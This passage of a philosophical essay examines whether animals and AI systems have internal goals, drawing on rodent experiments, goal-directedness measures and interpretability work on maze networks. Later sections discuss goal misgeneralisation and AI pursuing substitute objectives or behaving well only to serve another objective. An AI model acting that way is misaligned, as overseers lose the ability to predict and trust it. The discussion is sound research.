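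Enactivists can accept all of these results and still deny that the rat's sensitivity to consequences involves content. They could say that eating, pressing and being ill have changed the rat, so that it is no longer drawn to press the lever. This is true, but the rat never became ill at the lever, and there is no pellet in the test for it to respond to. Something in the rat has to connect the press with the food and the food with the illness. The selective effect in Rescorla's experiment also requires the rat to keep what it has learned about each food separate.

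The rat's expectation can also be wrong. During the test the lever produces nothing, but a rat that still likes the pellets presses it anyway. The rat's internal state stands for an outcome, guides its action and fails to match what happens, which is enough to make it a representation in the strict sense used here. Hutto and Myin would deny that this mismatch makes the state false, as they would for the bacterium, but they would still need the same separate internal states to explain why the rat stops pressing for one food and keeps working for another.

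## Mice in mazes, and the brain cells that track goals

A rat at a lever only has to remember what the lever produces, but a rat that takes a new route to food also has to know where things are. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn this even without a reward. In an experiment he published with Charles Honzik in 1930, rats that found food at the end of a maze every day gradually made fewer wrong turns. Other rats found nothing for ten days and improved only slightly. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they soon made as few errors as the rats that had always found food. Tolman called this "latent learning", because the rats had already learned the maze but had no reason to show it. Thorndike's law of effect does not predict this result, since no food had strengthened the correct turns.

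In his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", Tolman proposed that rats form something like a map of their surroundings. *Decoding the cognitive map* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2014) describes this map as a learning system that lets an animal rearrange its past experience to predict the future. Many philosophers and psychologists regard Tolman's article as the first great argument for inner representations. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that they misread it by projecting later psychology onto it. If so, Tolman is a poor authority for representationalism, but his rats' behaviour still needs an explanation. Latent learning also suggests that an animal can know a place without having a goal there, because the rats knew the layout before they had anything to look for in it.

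### Learning a labyrinth in ten drinks

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave mice a much harder maze and left them alone with it for seven hours. Each mouse could walk from its cage into a dark labyrinth whose corridor split in two at each of six levels, making 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end had a spout that gave a drop of water when the mouse poked it, and then nothing for 90 seconds. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink only there. Another ten had water in their cages and got none in the maze.

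All the thirsty mice found the spout within 2,000 seconds. The shortest route from the entrance required six correct decisions in a row, each with three options (including turning back), so a mouse choosing at random would get it right about once in 729 attempts. The mice took this route reliably after about ten drinks. Late in the night, about three quarters of their trips to the water were perfect. By comparison, a mouse needs about 10,000 trials to learn to turn a small wheel one way or the other depending on where a light appears.

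To test whether the mice were following their own scent, Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze by half a turn after four mice had learned the route, so that any trail would now lead to the dead end opposite the water. Three of the four went to the water first, and the fourth visited the wrong place only once before finding it. The mice visited the wrong place somewhat more often than before, so they had noticed the change. But they did not depend on marks in the maze and were guided mostly by something internal.

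However, a mouse can remember a route without having a map of the maze. One of the thirsty mice's most popular destinations was the dead end diametrically opposite the water, where a mouse ends up if it takes a wrong turn at the first junction and then follows a memorised list of turns. But at least five of the ten thirsty mice later suddenly began to take long, direct routes to the water from all over the maze. The longest possible direct route passed through 11 junctions. In one mouse, these long routes became five times as frequent after about 35 minutes in the maze, well after it had begun to collect water regularly. A single list of turns from the entrance cannot produce these routes, because the correct turns depend on where the mouse starts.

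Other impressive behaviour in the labyrinth may not need a map. On their first trip into the maze, most mice went as far as a dead end and then ran straight home, often by a different path from the one they had taken in. At every junction on the way back, the turn off the straight corridor leads home, so a mouse that always takes this turn will get home from anywhere, much as Herbert did with its turning rules. The mice also checked the dead ends far more efficiently than a random walker would, but a simulated walker that remembered only its last move and had four turning biases, such as a preference for alternating left and right, was about 87 per cent as efficient as the mice.

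Later experiments make it harder to explain everything by such rules. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* (2024) trained mice to run from their cage to one food site and then to another. After the food was removed, the mice could travel from the second site to the first along a path they had never practised. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) moved eight mice through a series of four mazes. One maze was designed to distinguish mice that simply headed towards the goal from mice that used the maze's structure. With experience, the mice took fewer unnecessary steps in every maze, and they improved most in that one.

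### Running to the edge of a missing wall

Mice also learn routes to safety. In *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations* (Shamash, Olesen and colleagues, 2021), a wall stood between the mouse and a shelter, and the researchers played a threatening sound. At first the mice ran straight towards the shelter and used their senses to get around the wall. Within twenty minutes they learned to run first to the edge of the wall and then to the shelter. *Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), an account from the institute where the researchers worked, reports that the mice did this even with the lights off. When the researchers took the wall away, the mice kept running to where its edge had been, although a direct path was now open. They made the same detour when they were looking for food and had no reason to hurry.

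Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, investigated how mice learn these intermediate goals. While exploring, the mice sometimes ran spontaneously towards the edge of the wall. In one group, crossing an invisible line during these runs switched on a light that activated a motor area of the brain, making the mouse stop and turn. These mice explored the platform and the wall as much as the others did. After the wall was removed, uninterrupted mice headed for where the edge had been in 42 per cent of their escapes, compared with 13 per cent for interrupted mice.

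The light does not seem to have simply taught the mice to avoid that path, because when the researchers let mice make two such crossings before the interruptions began, 65 per cent of their later escapes headed for the missing edge. Apparently, the mice had to run to the edge to learn to head for it when escaping.

However, the mice had learned a place, not merely a movement to repeat. In another group, the researchers interrupted runs to the edge that began inside the zone where the threat would later sound, but allowed runs that began beside it. In the test, 63 per cent of escapes from the threat zone still headed for the edge. Whether the mice went there depended on where they were when they heard the sound, and those already near the shelter ran straight to it.

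### Cells that fire for a place and for progress

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire when the rat is in a particular place. These "place cells" looked like the physical basis of Tolman's map, but they track only the animal's current location and not its destination.

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) looked for neural activity representing places other than the animal's current location. They recorded up to 250 neurons at once in each of four rats, in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The rats alternated between searching for liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well and getting more from a "home" well, which changed daily. For the first 19 rounds each day, the unpredictable well was always a new one, so every trip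 home had a new combination of start and finish.

When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in rapid sequence, as if the rat were running across the arena. A sequence lasted about a tenth of a second and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than anywhere else. They matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken, even on new routes. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than the home well, the sequences matched that path and the home well featured less in them.

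Place cells can also fire in sequences that correspond to places the animal has never been. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues report in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* that after rats watched food arrive in an unvisited part of a maze, their place cells later fired in sequences corresponding to that part, but not to a similar part without food. It is less clear which kind of hippocampal activity carries information about the goal. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, found this information in sequences during movement. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) found it in bursts during pauses, but not in the sequences during movement.

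El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024, *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*) recorded from the medial frontal cortex of mice, which includes the prelimbic region that rats need for goal-directed lever pressing. Thirteen mice learned to collect water from four places on a grid of nine, in a fixed order that repeated as a loop. The four places changed from task to task, and most of the mice did 40 tasks. Experienced mice could use the loop straight away. After finding the fourth drink in a new task, they tended to take the shortest path back to the first place, a trip they had never made in that task.

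About 74 per cent of the frontal neurons fired according to what fraction of the way the mouse had got to its next drink, whatever the total distance. A cell that fires at the halfway point would fire after one second if the drink were two seconds away, and after three seconds if it were six seconds away. Neither speed nor elapsed time nor distance explained the pattern.

Some of these cells also tracked particular places. One cell might fire a fixed number of drinks after the mouse had drunk in the top left corner, wherever the mouse was by then. Because the task is a loop of four drinks, a cell that fires three drinks after the corner also fires one drink before the mouse is due back there. Together, such cells could store the whole sequence of places to visit. When one of them was more active than usual at its usual point in the loop, the mouse was more likely to return later in the loop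 to the place that cell tracked, often tens of seconds afterwards. This held after El-Gaby and colleagues accounted for the mouse's choices in the previous ten rounds.

### What would make these cells represent a goal?

"Goal cell" can be a misleading name. The halfway cell fires halfway to every drink, so its firing doesn't indicate which one the mouse is heading for, just as a progress bar at 50 per cent doesn't show which file a computer is copying. Progress cells could help a mouse organise its behaviour, but the cells tied to particular places and the hippocampal sequences that end at the home well are better candidates for an internal goal.

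These candidates are at least independent of the present stimulus. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats were away from the home well when the sequences ran to it, and the sequences did not simply follow the direction the rats were facing. The governor's arms, by contrast, can respond only to the spindle they are attached to.

Error is harder to show in the cells themselves. Suppose an experimenter moves the chocolate to a new well without the rat noticing. Activity that merely correlated with the chocolate's true location would shift to the new well, whereas activity that represents where the rat expects to find chocolate should keep leading to the old well until the rat discovers the change. The escaping mice made this kind of mistake when they ran to an edge that no longer existed, but that evidence comes from behaviour, not from recordings of brain cells.

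It is also unclear what the activity represents. A sequence that ends at the home well might represent the well as a place, the chocolate expected there, or the path the rat is about to run. The signal for home was weaker before trips elsewhere, which suggests that the sequences do more than recall a favourite place, but this does not show whether they represent the goal or the path. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) describes nine rats running between goals on a track with ten wells. Their hippocampal cells kept separate but aligned maps for journeys to different goals, so the activity depended on where the rat was going as well as where it was. The paper attributes the organisation of these maps to goal states in the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, a structure near the centre of the brain.

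Finally, other parts of the brain have to use the activity, and only an experiment that changes it can show that they do.

### Changing the activity

*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which researchers used light to silence hippocampal cells, either only while the animal was in a start box or also while it crossed the arena. They found that activity during the decision was necessary when the animal had to rely on the layout of its surroundings, but not when it could rely on directions relative to its own body. This is good evidence that animals use the hippocampus to choose a destination on an internal map, and it also shows that they have another way to navigate.

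Silencing a whole region does not show that the particular place represented affects where the animal goes. To test that, an experimenter has to produce the activity for one place. Researchers at University College London came close to this in 2020, when they activated a few place cells for important locations in a virtual corridor and changed how mice behaved in a spatial memory task. Their result supports the claim that mice use place cells as a record of location. The matching test for a goal would be to activate the frontal cells tied to one drinking place and see whether the mouse goes there instead of to the correct one.

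A preprint from September 2026 complicates this account. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) tested mutant mice that lack a neocortex and hippocampus, and so have neither hippocampal place cells nor frontal progress cells. These mice still learned a complex route within hours, applied what they had learned to similar problems, and remembered the task for weeks. They learned more slowly, mainly because they explored less efficiently. Computer modelling suggested that much of the learning happened before the first reward, which fits Tolman's account of latent learning.

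One explanation is that normal mice use the hippocampus for work that other parts of the brain can also do. A mutant brain has also developed without these structures, so it may be organised differently from the start. The task may also matter, because the goal in *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) stays in one place, whereas Pfeiffer and Foster moved theirs every day to make the rats rely on the hippocampus. Whichever explanation is right, having a goal does not require the particular cells that neuroscientists have studied most. A realist can accept this, because the definition of an internal goal does not require it to be in a particular part of the brain.

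### The enactive reading of rodent maps

Hutto and Myin accept that place cells help rodents find their way, but deny that the cells have content, for the same reason they deny it of bacteria. Defenders of representation usually reply that place cells form a map, which is more than a set of detectors. Cells for neighbouring places fire close together in a sequence, so the relations among the cells resemble those among the places. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue, as Gładziejewski did for generative models, that this resemblance explains why the animal succeeds. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Hutto answer that an animal can exploit a resemblance that has no content. For example, a key opens a lock because their shapes match, even though the key does not describe the lock.

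The comparison to a key is partly fair, but a key works only inside its lock, whereas the cells in Pfeiffer and Foster's rats traced a path to another well while the rats sat still at one.

Animals' mistakes give the representationalist a better answer. When a mouse runs to where the edge of a wall used to be, even though the way to the shelter is now clear, it has no wall to respond to. We can explain its direction only by mentioning where the edge was, which means that something in the mouse has preserved this location. An enactivist can say, as with the rat at the lever, that experience has only changed what the animal is disposed to do. The 2023 experiments partly support this, because the mice had to act to learn. But the mice also headed for the edge from places where they had not practised, and ignored it when they were already near the shelter. A disposition this flexible depends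 on stored, and in this case outdated, information about a location.

Hutto and Myin could still refuse to call the stored information false. That choice of word made no difference to the explanation of the bacterium's behaviour, but explaining the mouse's behaviour requires comparing the location it has stored with the actual layout of the platform. This comparison is most of what representationalists mean by error.

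### Do mice have goals?

Mice have goals, such as drinking at a particular spout or reaching a particular shelter. The best evidence for this comes from combining several results, because no single experiment tests everything. The labyrinth study shows that mice remember where water is, but nobody made the water unattractive to trained mice, the test that worked so well with rats. The frontal recordings fill part of this gap. When El-Gaby and colleagues moved the four drinks, the mice changed their destinations but kept what they knew about the grid and the loop. Something that specified the destinations had changed while the rest stayed the same, as the definition of an internal goal requires. However, the change came from new experience, not from an experimenter altering the internal state directly.

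Escape also depends on an outcome, although it looks more like a reflex. *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice* (2017) reports that a threatening sound always made mice flee when they were out in the open. The sound was almost as loud inside the shelter, but mice already there fled only 6 per cent of the time, so the sound alone does not trigger escape.

It does not follow that a mouse has the goal of surviving. Drinking and hiding help it survive, but thirst and fear are enough to explain them, and adding a survival goal would not improve our predictions. In the labyrinth, the thirsty mice went exploring after about 90 per cent of their drinks, and the mice with water in their cages spent 44 per cent of the night in a maze that held no reward for them. Exploring probably helps wild mice find food and escape routes, which would explain why the tendency evolved,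 but a mouse can have the tendency without any state that specifies survival. Similarly, rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy. This is easy to explain if they want sweet things, and it resembles the bacterium's swim towards fucose.

The Transmitter's essay on agency suggests that the hardest thing to understand about animals may be how competing objectives together produce behaviour. A mouse that hears a threat on its way to water has to give up one outcome for another, and it usually survives if it chooses well. Enactivists can reasonably judge this choice by whether the mouse survives, as they do with the bacterium, but nobody could change that standard on its own, the way El-Gaby and colleagues changed where the mice went to drink.

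## The simulated mouse, and measuring a goal from behaviour alone

Someone who wants to know whether a computer program pursues a goal can often observe only its behaviour. Several researchers have therefore tried to turn the intentional stance into a measurement. A common test case is a simulated mouse in a grid world, a simple environment made of squares.

In the smallest version, three squares stand in a row and the mouse starts in the middle. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and takes one step. If it goes to the cheese every time, it seems to want the cheese, and if it does so half the time, it does no better than chance. A mouse that gets the cheese on 80 per cent of trials is harder to interpret.

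### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better than chance one can predict the mouse's choices by assuming that it is trying to get the cheese. Real agents make mistakes, so the prediction comes from a noisy optimiser, which tends to pick the better option but sometimes picks the worse one. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the optimiser moves towards the cheese with probability

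P = exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)]

The number β determines how reliable the optimiser is. It moves at random when β is 0, gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time when β is 0.69, and approaches a 100 per cent success rate as β grows. For any given success rate, this formula assumes as little as possible about the optimiser's choices, which is what "maximum entropy" means.

If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p, its score is

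score = p ln P + (1 − p) ln(1 − P) − ln(1/2)

with β set to whatever value makes the score highest. That is always the value at which P equals p. The three mice therefore score

always towards the cheese: ln 1 − ln(1/2) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

80 per cent of the time: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln(1/2) ≈ 0.19

half the time: ln(1/2) − ln(1/2) = 0

A score of 0.69 means each choice is twice as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under chance. Over ten trials, the whole record is about 1,000 times as probable. For the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, ten trials typically favour the cheese hypothesis by a factor of only about seven.

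Adjusting β also keeps the score from depending on the arbitrary units used to value the cheese. If β were always 1, a mouse that always reached the cheese would score higher when the cheese was worth 2 than when it was worth 1, although its behaviour would be the same. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident, but mention that one could give this mouse a negative score instead.

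However, it is easy to do better than chance. A mouse with a built-in rule to turn towards the smell of cheese would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that pictured the cheese and planned how to reach it. The score can show which outcome the mouse reliably brings about, but not whether anything inside the mouse specifies that outcome.

### Agents, devices and a mouse on ice

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already used a tougher comparison. They described a system either as an agent, by giving the goal it pursues, or as a device, by giving its response to each input. They gave the two descriptions even odds at the start, then updated the odds with Bayes' theorem as the system moved.

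The system was a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It could be described as an agent trying to reach one of the balloons, with some rate of error, or as a device that chose each move from its last move and the square in front of it, using a rule such as "turn right at a wall". When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were more than 900 to one in favour of an agent. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

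The comparison has no option for "neither". When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, both kinds of description fitted badly, but the calculation still gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device.

An agent in this sense can be purely reactive. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on which description is simpler, as in Dennett's account of real patterns, and an "agent" need not have an internal goal.

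In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They instead propose a causal test, in which a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects, provided it could find out about the change.

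The simulated mouse stands on ice and slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If an experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time, trying to go left gives it the same 70 per cent chance. The mouse passes the test if it discovers this over repeated trials and switches to trying to go left, and fails if it keeps trying to go right.

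Most of Hershberger's chicks fail this test because they kept chasing their food cup, which drove it away. In an ordinary farmyard, the same chicks would score high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

A thermostat also fails, because it would keep switching on the device in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat trained networks similarly, because training in a different environment would have produced a different network, but a finished network that has stopped learning does not generally adapt. In their view, simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. One could likewise say that *E. coli* owes much of its goal-directedness to natural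 selection.

The causal test has a weakness too, because the person applying it must decide which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse can count as an agent under one labelling and not under another. But they concede that their own score applies only to the conditions in which the mouse was observed. Changing the conditions, as the causal test does, might distinguish a true goal from one that merely coincided with it.

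### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern cases where the mouse's choices make no difference. If the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any cheese-seeker could. If a stone replaces the mouse, it cannot move, so it too does as well as it can. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, moving at random is an optimal way to reach the black hole. They argue that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

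MacDermott and colleagues can answer this, because they prove that the score is 0 whenever a system cannot affect the outcome. All behaviour then has the same expected utility, so the optimiser that makes the fewest assumptions chooses at random, and its predictions are exactly as good as chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in the empty maze, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards cheese. This is true but does not undermine the measure, because choosing at random also scores 0.

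They accept that the proof may cover the stone, but they think the result for the black hole depends on how it is modelled, because moving left and moving right can lead to different states. A modeller could count the route as part of the outcome, and a mouse that always went left would then score 0.69 for arriving from the left. That is a different goal from ending up in the hole, for which the score is still 0.

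The empty maze does reveal a limitation. The rats' lever presses in the devaluation tests were the best evidence of what they wanted, but the rats would have scored 0 for obtaining pellets throughout, because no press could produce one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean there is no goal.

### How finely can one specify a goal?

It is harder to say exactly what the mouse's goal is. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether cream cheese would do, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy the goal of "obtaining" it. Any goal can be changed by adding a condition. For example, winning a tennis match is a different goal from winning it within a certain time. They see no general way to tell which version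 of a goal a system has.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. Rescorla spoiled one of two foods and showed that his rats wanted a particular food, not just food in general. An experimenter could test the simulated mouse in a similar way, by putting cheddar on one side of the grid and cream cheese on the other.

However, ordinary behaviour can point to the wrong version of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that crossed a grid of 40 squares to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four and gave the agent an optimal strategy for each size. Its score for reaching the region fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more strategies did well when the region was larger. They also searched a wide range of possible goals for the one that best predicted the agent's path. The score for that goal stayed between about 32 and 35, because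 the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, and a goal limited to those squares fitted its path better than the whole region did. The best-fitting goal was therefore not the one the researchers had used to compute the agent's strategy.

One of their theorems points to a similar problem. If the mouse's movements affect whether it eats only by bringing it to the square with the cheese, its score for eating can never be higher than its score for reaching that square. To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter would have to break the connection between them, for example with a devaluation test.

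Experiments cannot settle some questions about a mouse's goal, because the answers make no difference to anything a mouse could do. Whether it wants to legally own the cheese or only to eat it is probably one of them. A realist about goals need not worry about these questions, since a mouse can have a definite goal that is less precise than an English sentence about it. The objection has more force for a system that handles language, which could distinguish owning cheese from eating it.

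### Two mice

The grid becomes more complicated if two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other does, and the diagrams used to calculate the score cannot contain such loops. Game theory has methods for handling these loops, but they require assumptions about whether the mice are partners or rivals, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or bad at picking up the scent.

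An observer can avoid part of this problem by treating one mouse's habits as fixed. That mouse then becomes part of the other's environment, and the usual calculation applies. This can describe a contest that has already happened, but it can't predict what either mouse will do once its rival changes tactics. The objection therefore still applies to systems that keep adapting to one another, but it shows only that their goals are hard to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent.

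### Does the choice of description make goals a fiction?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score of this kind shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system. They add that people who look for intentional behaviour will "of course find instances of it". The results do not support this last claim, because they show that the goal hypothesis can fail. The random mouse scored 0, and the circling triangle was classified as a device by a very large margin.

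The results do depend on the observer's choices. MacDermott and colleagues concede that any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They say that scoring a language model for producing the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the outcome a system really pursues.

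The comparison between agents and devices depends on which mechanical rules a device may follow. Orseau and colleagues consider letting a device be any computer program. Such a program could contain a general method for pursuing goals and a particular goal to pursue. Describing an agent as a device would then add only a fixed length to the description, so the odds in favour of "agent" could never exceed a certain limit, however long one watched. If devices are limited to simple rules, the odds can keep growing.

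Goal-directedness can still be real despite this dependence. A passenger who walks forward through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, once an observer has specified the outcome, the options and the environment, the mouse's score is a fact that the observer can get wrong. But no single number measures how goal-directed the mouse is in general. Dennett regarded the patterns that the intentional stance picks out as objective, although Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who follows him has to give up objective measurement. They are also open to a milder view, on which these measures are useful tools as long as researchers state their assumptions.

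The argument counts against treating a high score as the discovery of an internal goal, but it does not show that internal goals do not exist. Rajcic and Søgaard cite El-Gaby and colleagues' recordings as evidence that mice represent their progress through a task and need not represent a goal. This interpretation overlooks the cells in that study that tracked particular drinking places.

### Correcting for ability

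A mouse might miss the cheese because it doesn't care or because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by comparing a system's performance with the best that its abilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best with its abilities − random)

Suppose one mouse's nose points the right way 80 per cent of the time and the mouse always follows it. It gets the cheese on 80 per cent of trials, which is the best it can do, so its result is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. Another mouse has a perfect nose but also gets the cheese on only 80 per cent of trials, so its result is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The earlier score would be 0.19 for both mice if the observer recorded only where the cheese was and where the mouse went.

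Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in March and April 2025. The models moved simulated blocks by typing commands. In one task, each model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block. They then calculated how tall its towers would have been if it had estimated heights as accurately while building.

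Most of the models fell short of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it also had to build something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of the models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but left it well below its estimated ability.

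The models tested are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. A low result also does not show that a model lacks goals, because the method considers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would lead it to take few measurements. Everitt and colleagues compare this to how people and animals balance an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

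### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observing an agent's behaviour in one environment is not always enough to predict its choices in a new one. This holds even if the observer knows what outcome the agent is trying to maximise, the agent always picks the option it believes is best, and it has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the environment where it is observed.

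Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the population it knows, 40 per cent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Half of these patients recover with A and all of them recover with B, which is 20 and 40 per cent of the whole population. Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond. The AI might believe that all of them would recover with a given treatment or that none would, so its expected recovery rate could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent for A and from 40 to 100 per cent for B. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the observations equally well, one favouring A and the other B.

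An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the alternative's worst case. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients had already been at that blood pressure, and that 80 per cent of the whole population were at that level and recovered with B, compared with 30 per cent with A. The expected recovery rate would then be at most 40 per cent with A and at least 80 per cent with B, so the AI would not choose A. If the AI learns that the environment has changed, but the observer has no idea how, the observer can never rule out any choice from past behaviour.

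This is compatible with the proof by Richens and colleagues that one can recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices. Their agent accepts a wide range of goals, so an experimenter can test it in many ways, whereas the medical AI has only one goal. Bellot and colleagues also find that observing an agent in several environments narrows the possibilities.

So far the observer has known the AI's goal and been uncertain about its beliefs. But the AI might pursue a substitute for the outcome that the observer measures, such as its own conception of health. If the observer doesn't know how the two are related, the AI's past behaviour places no limits on what it will do in a new environment. If the substitute agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90 per cent of recoveries, past behaviour still places some limits, but looser ones. In the example, the AI could believe that B was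 up to 64 percentage points worse than A, instead of 40.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related concern that more capable systems may behave well because good behaviour serves some other objective. A perfect score for seeking cheese would not rule this out. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which outcomes it pursues, in a way that holds up when conditions change, but they considered such methods to be in their infancy.

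## Searching for goals inside trained networks

An artificial neural network is much easier to examine than a mouse's brain. Training sets the network's weights, and the network uses these and the current input to compute numbers called activations. Researchers can record every activation, overwrite any of them and rerun the network from the same position. Some of the first attempts to find a goal this way used another simulated mouse looking for cheese.

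### The cheese and the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. The network received an image of the maze and earned a reward when the mouse reached the cheese. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and still found its way to the corner. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new surroundings keeps its abilities but pursues a different outcome from the one rewarded in training. If the mouse had got stuck against the walls, the system would have lost its abilities instead.

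In training, reaching the cheese always meant reaching the corner, so the network was never rewarded for preferring one to the other. In another maze, the network learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. More varied training helps. In a game where the reward was a coin at the far end of each level, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the network much more likely to pursue the coin itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze to study how to prevent networks from learning unintended goals.

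*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network from the same project. During training, the cheese had appeared anywhere in a region of 5 by 5 squares in the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. It was more likely to do so when the straight-line distance to the cheese was short, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it.

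About halfway through the network, the researchers found 128 "channels", each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

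Raising a single activation out of 32,768 could also redirect the mouse, which then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But places far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target. Moving the cheese itself also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but their edits seem to have changed where the network represented the cheese as being, not what the mouse sought. A real mouse with a false belief about the cheese's location would behave the same way. In another experiment, they subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the activations. This reduced cheese-seeking, but they report that the effect was often the same as if the network had not detected the cheese. To show a separate goal, they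 would have needed to make the mouse seek something else while leaving the network's representation of the cheese intact.

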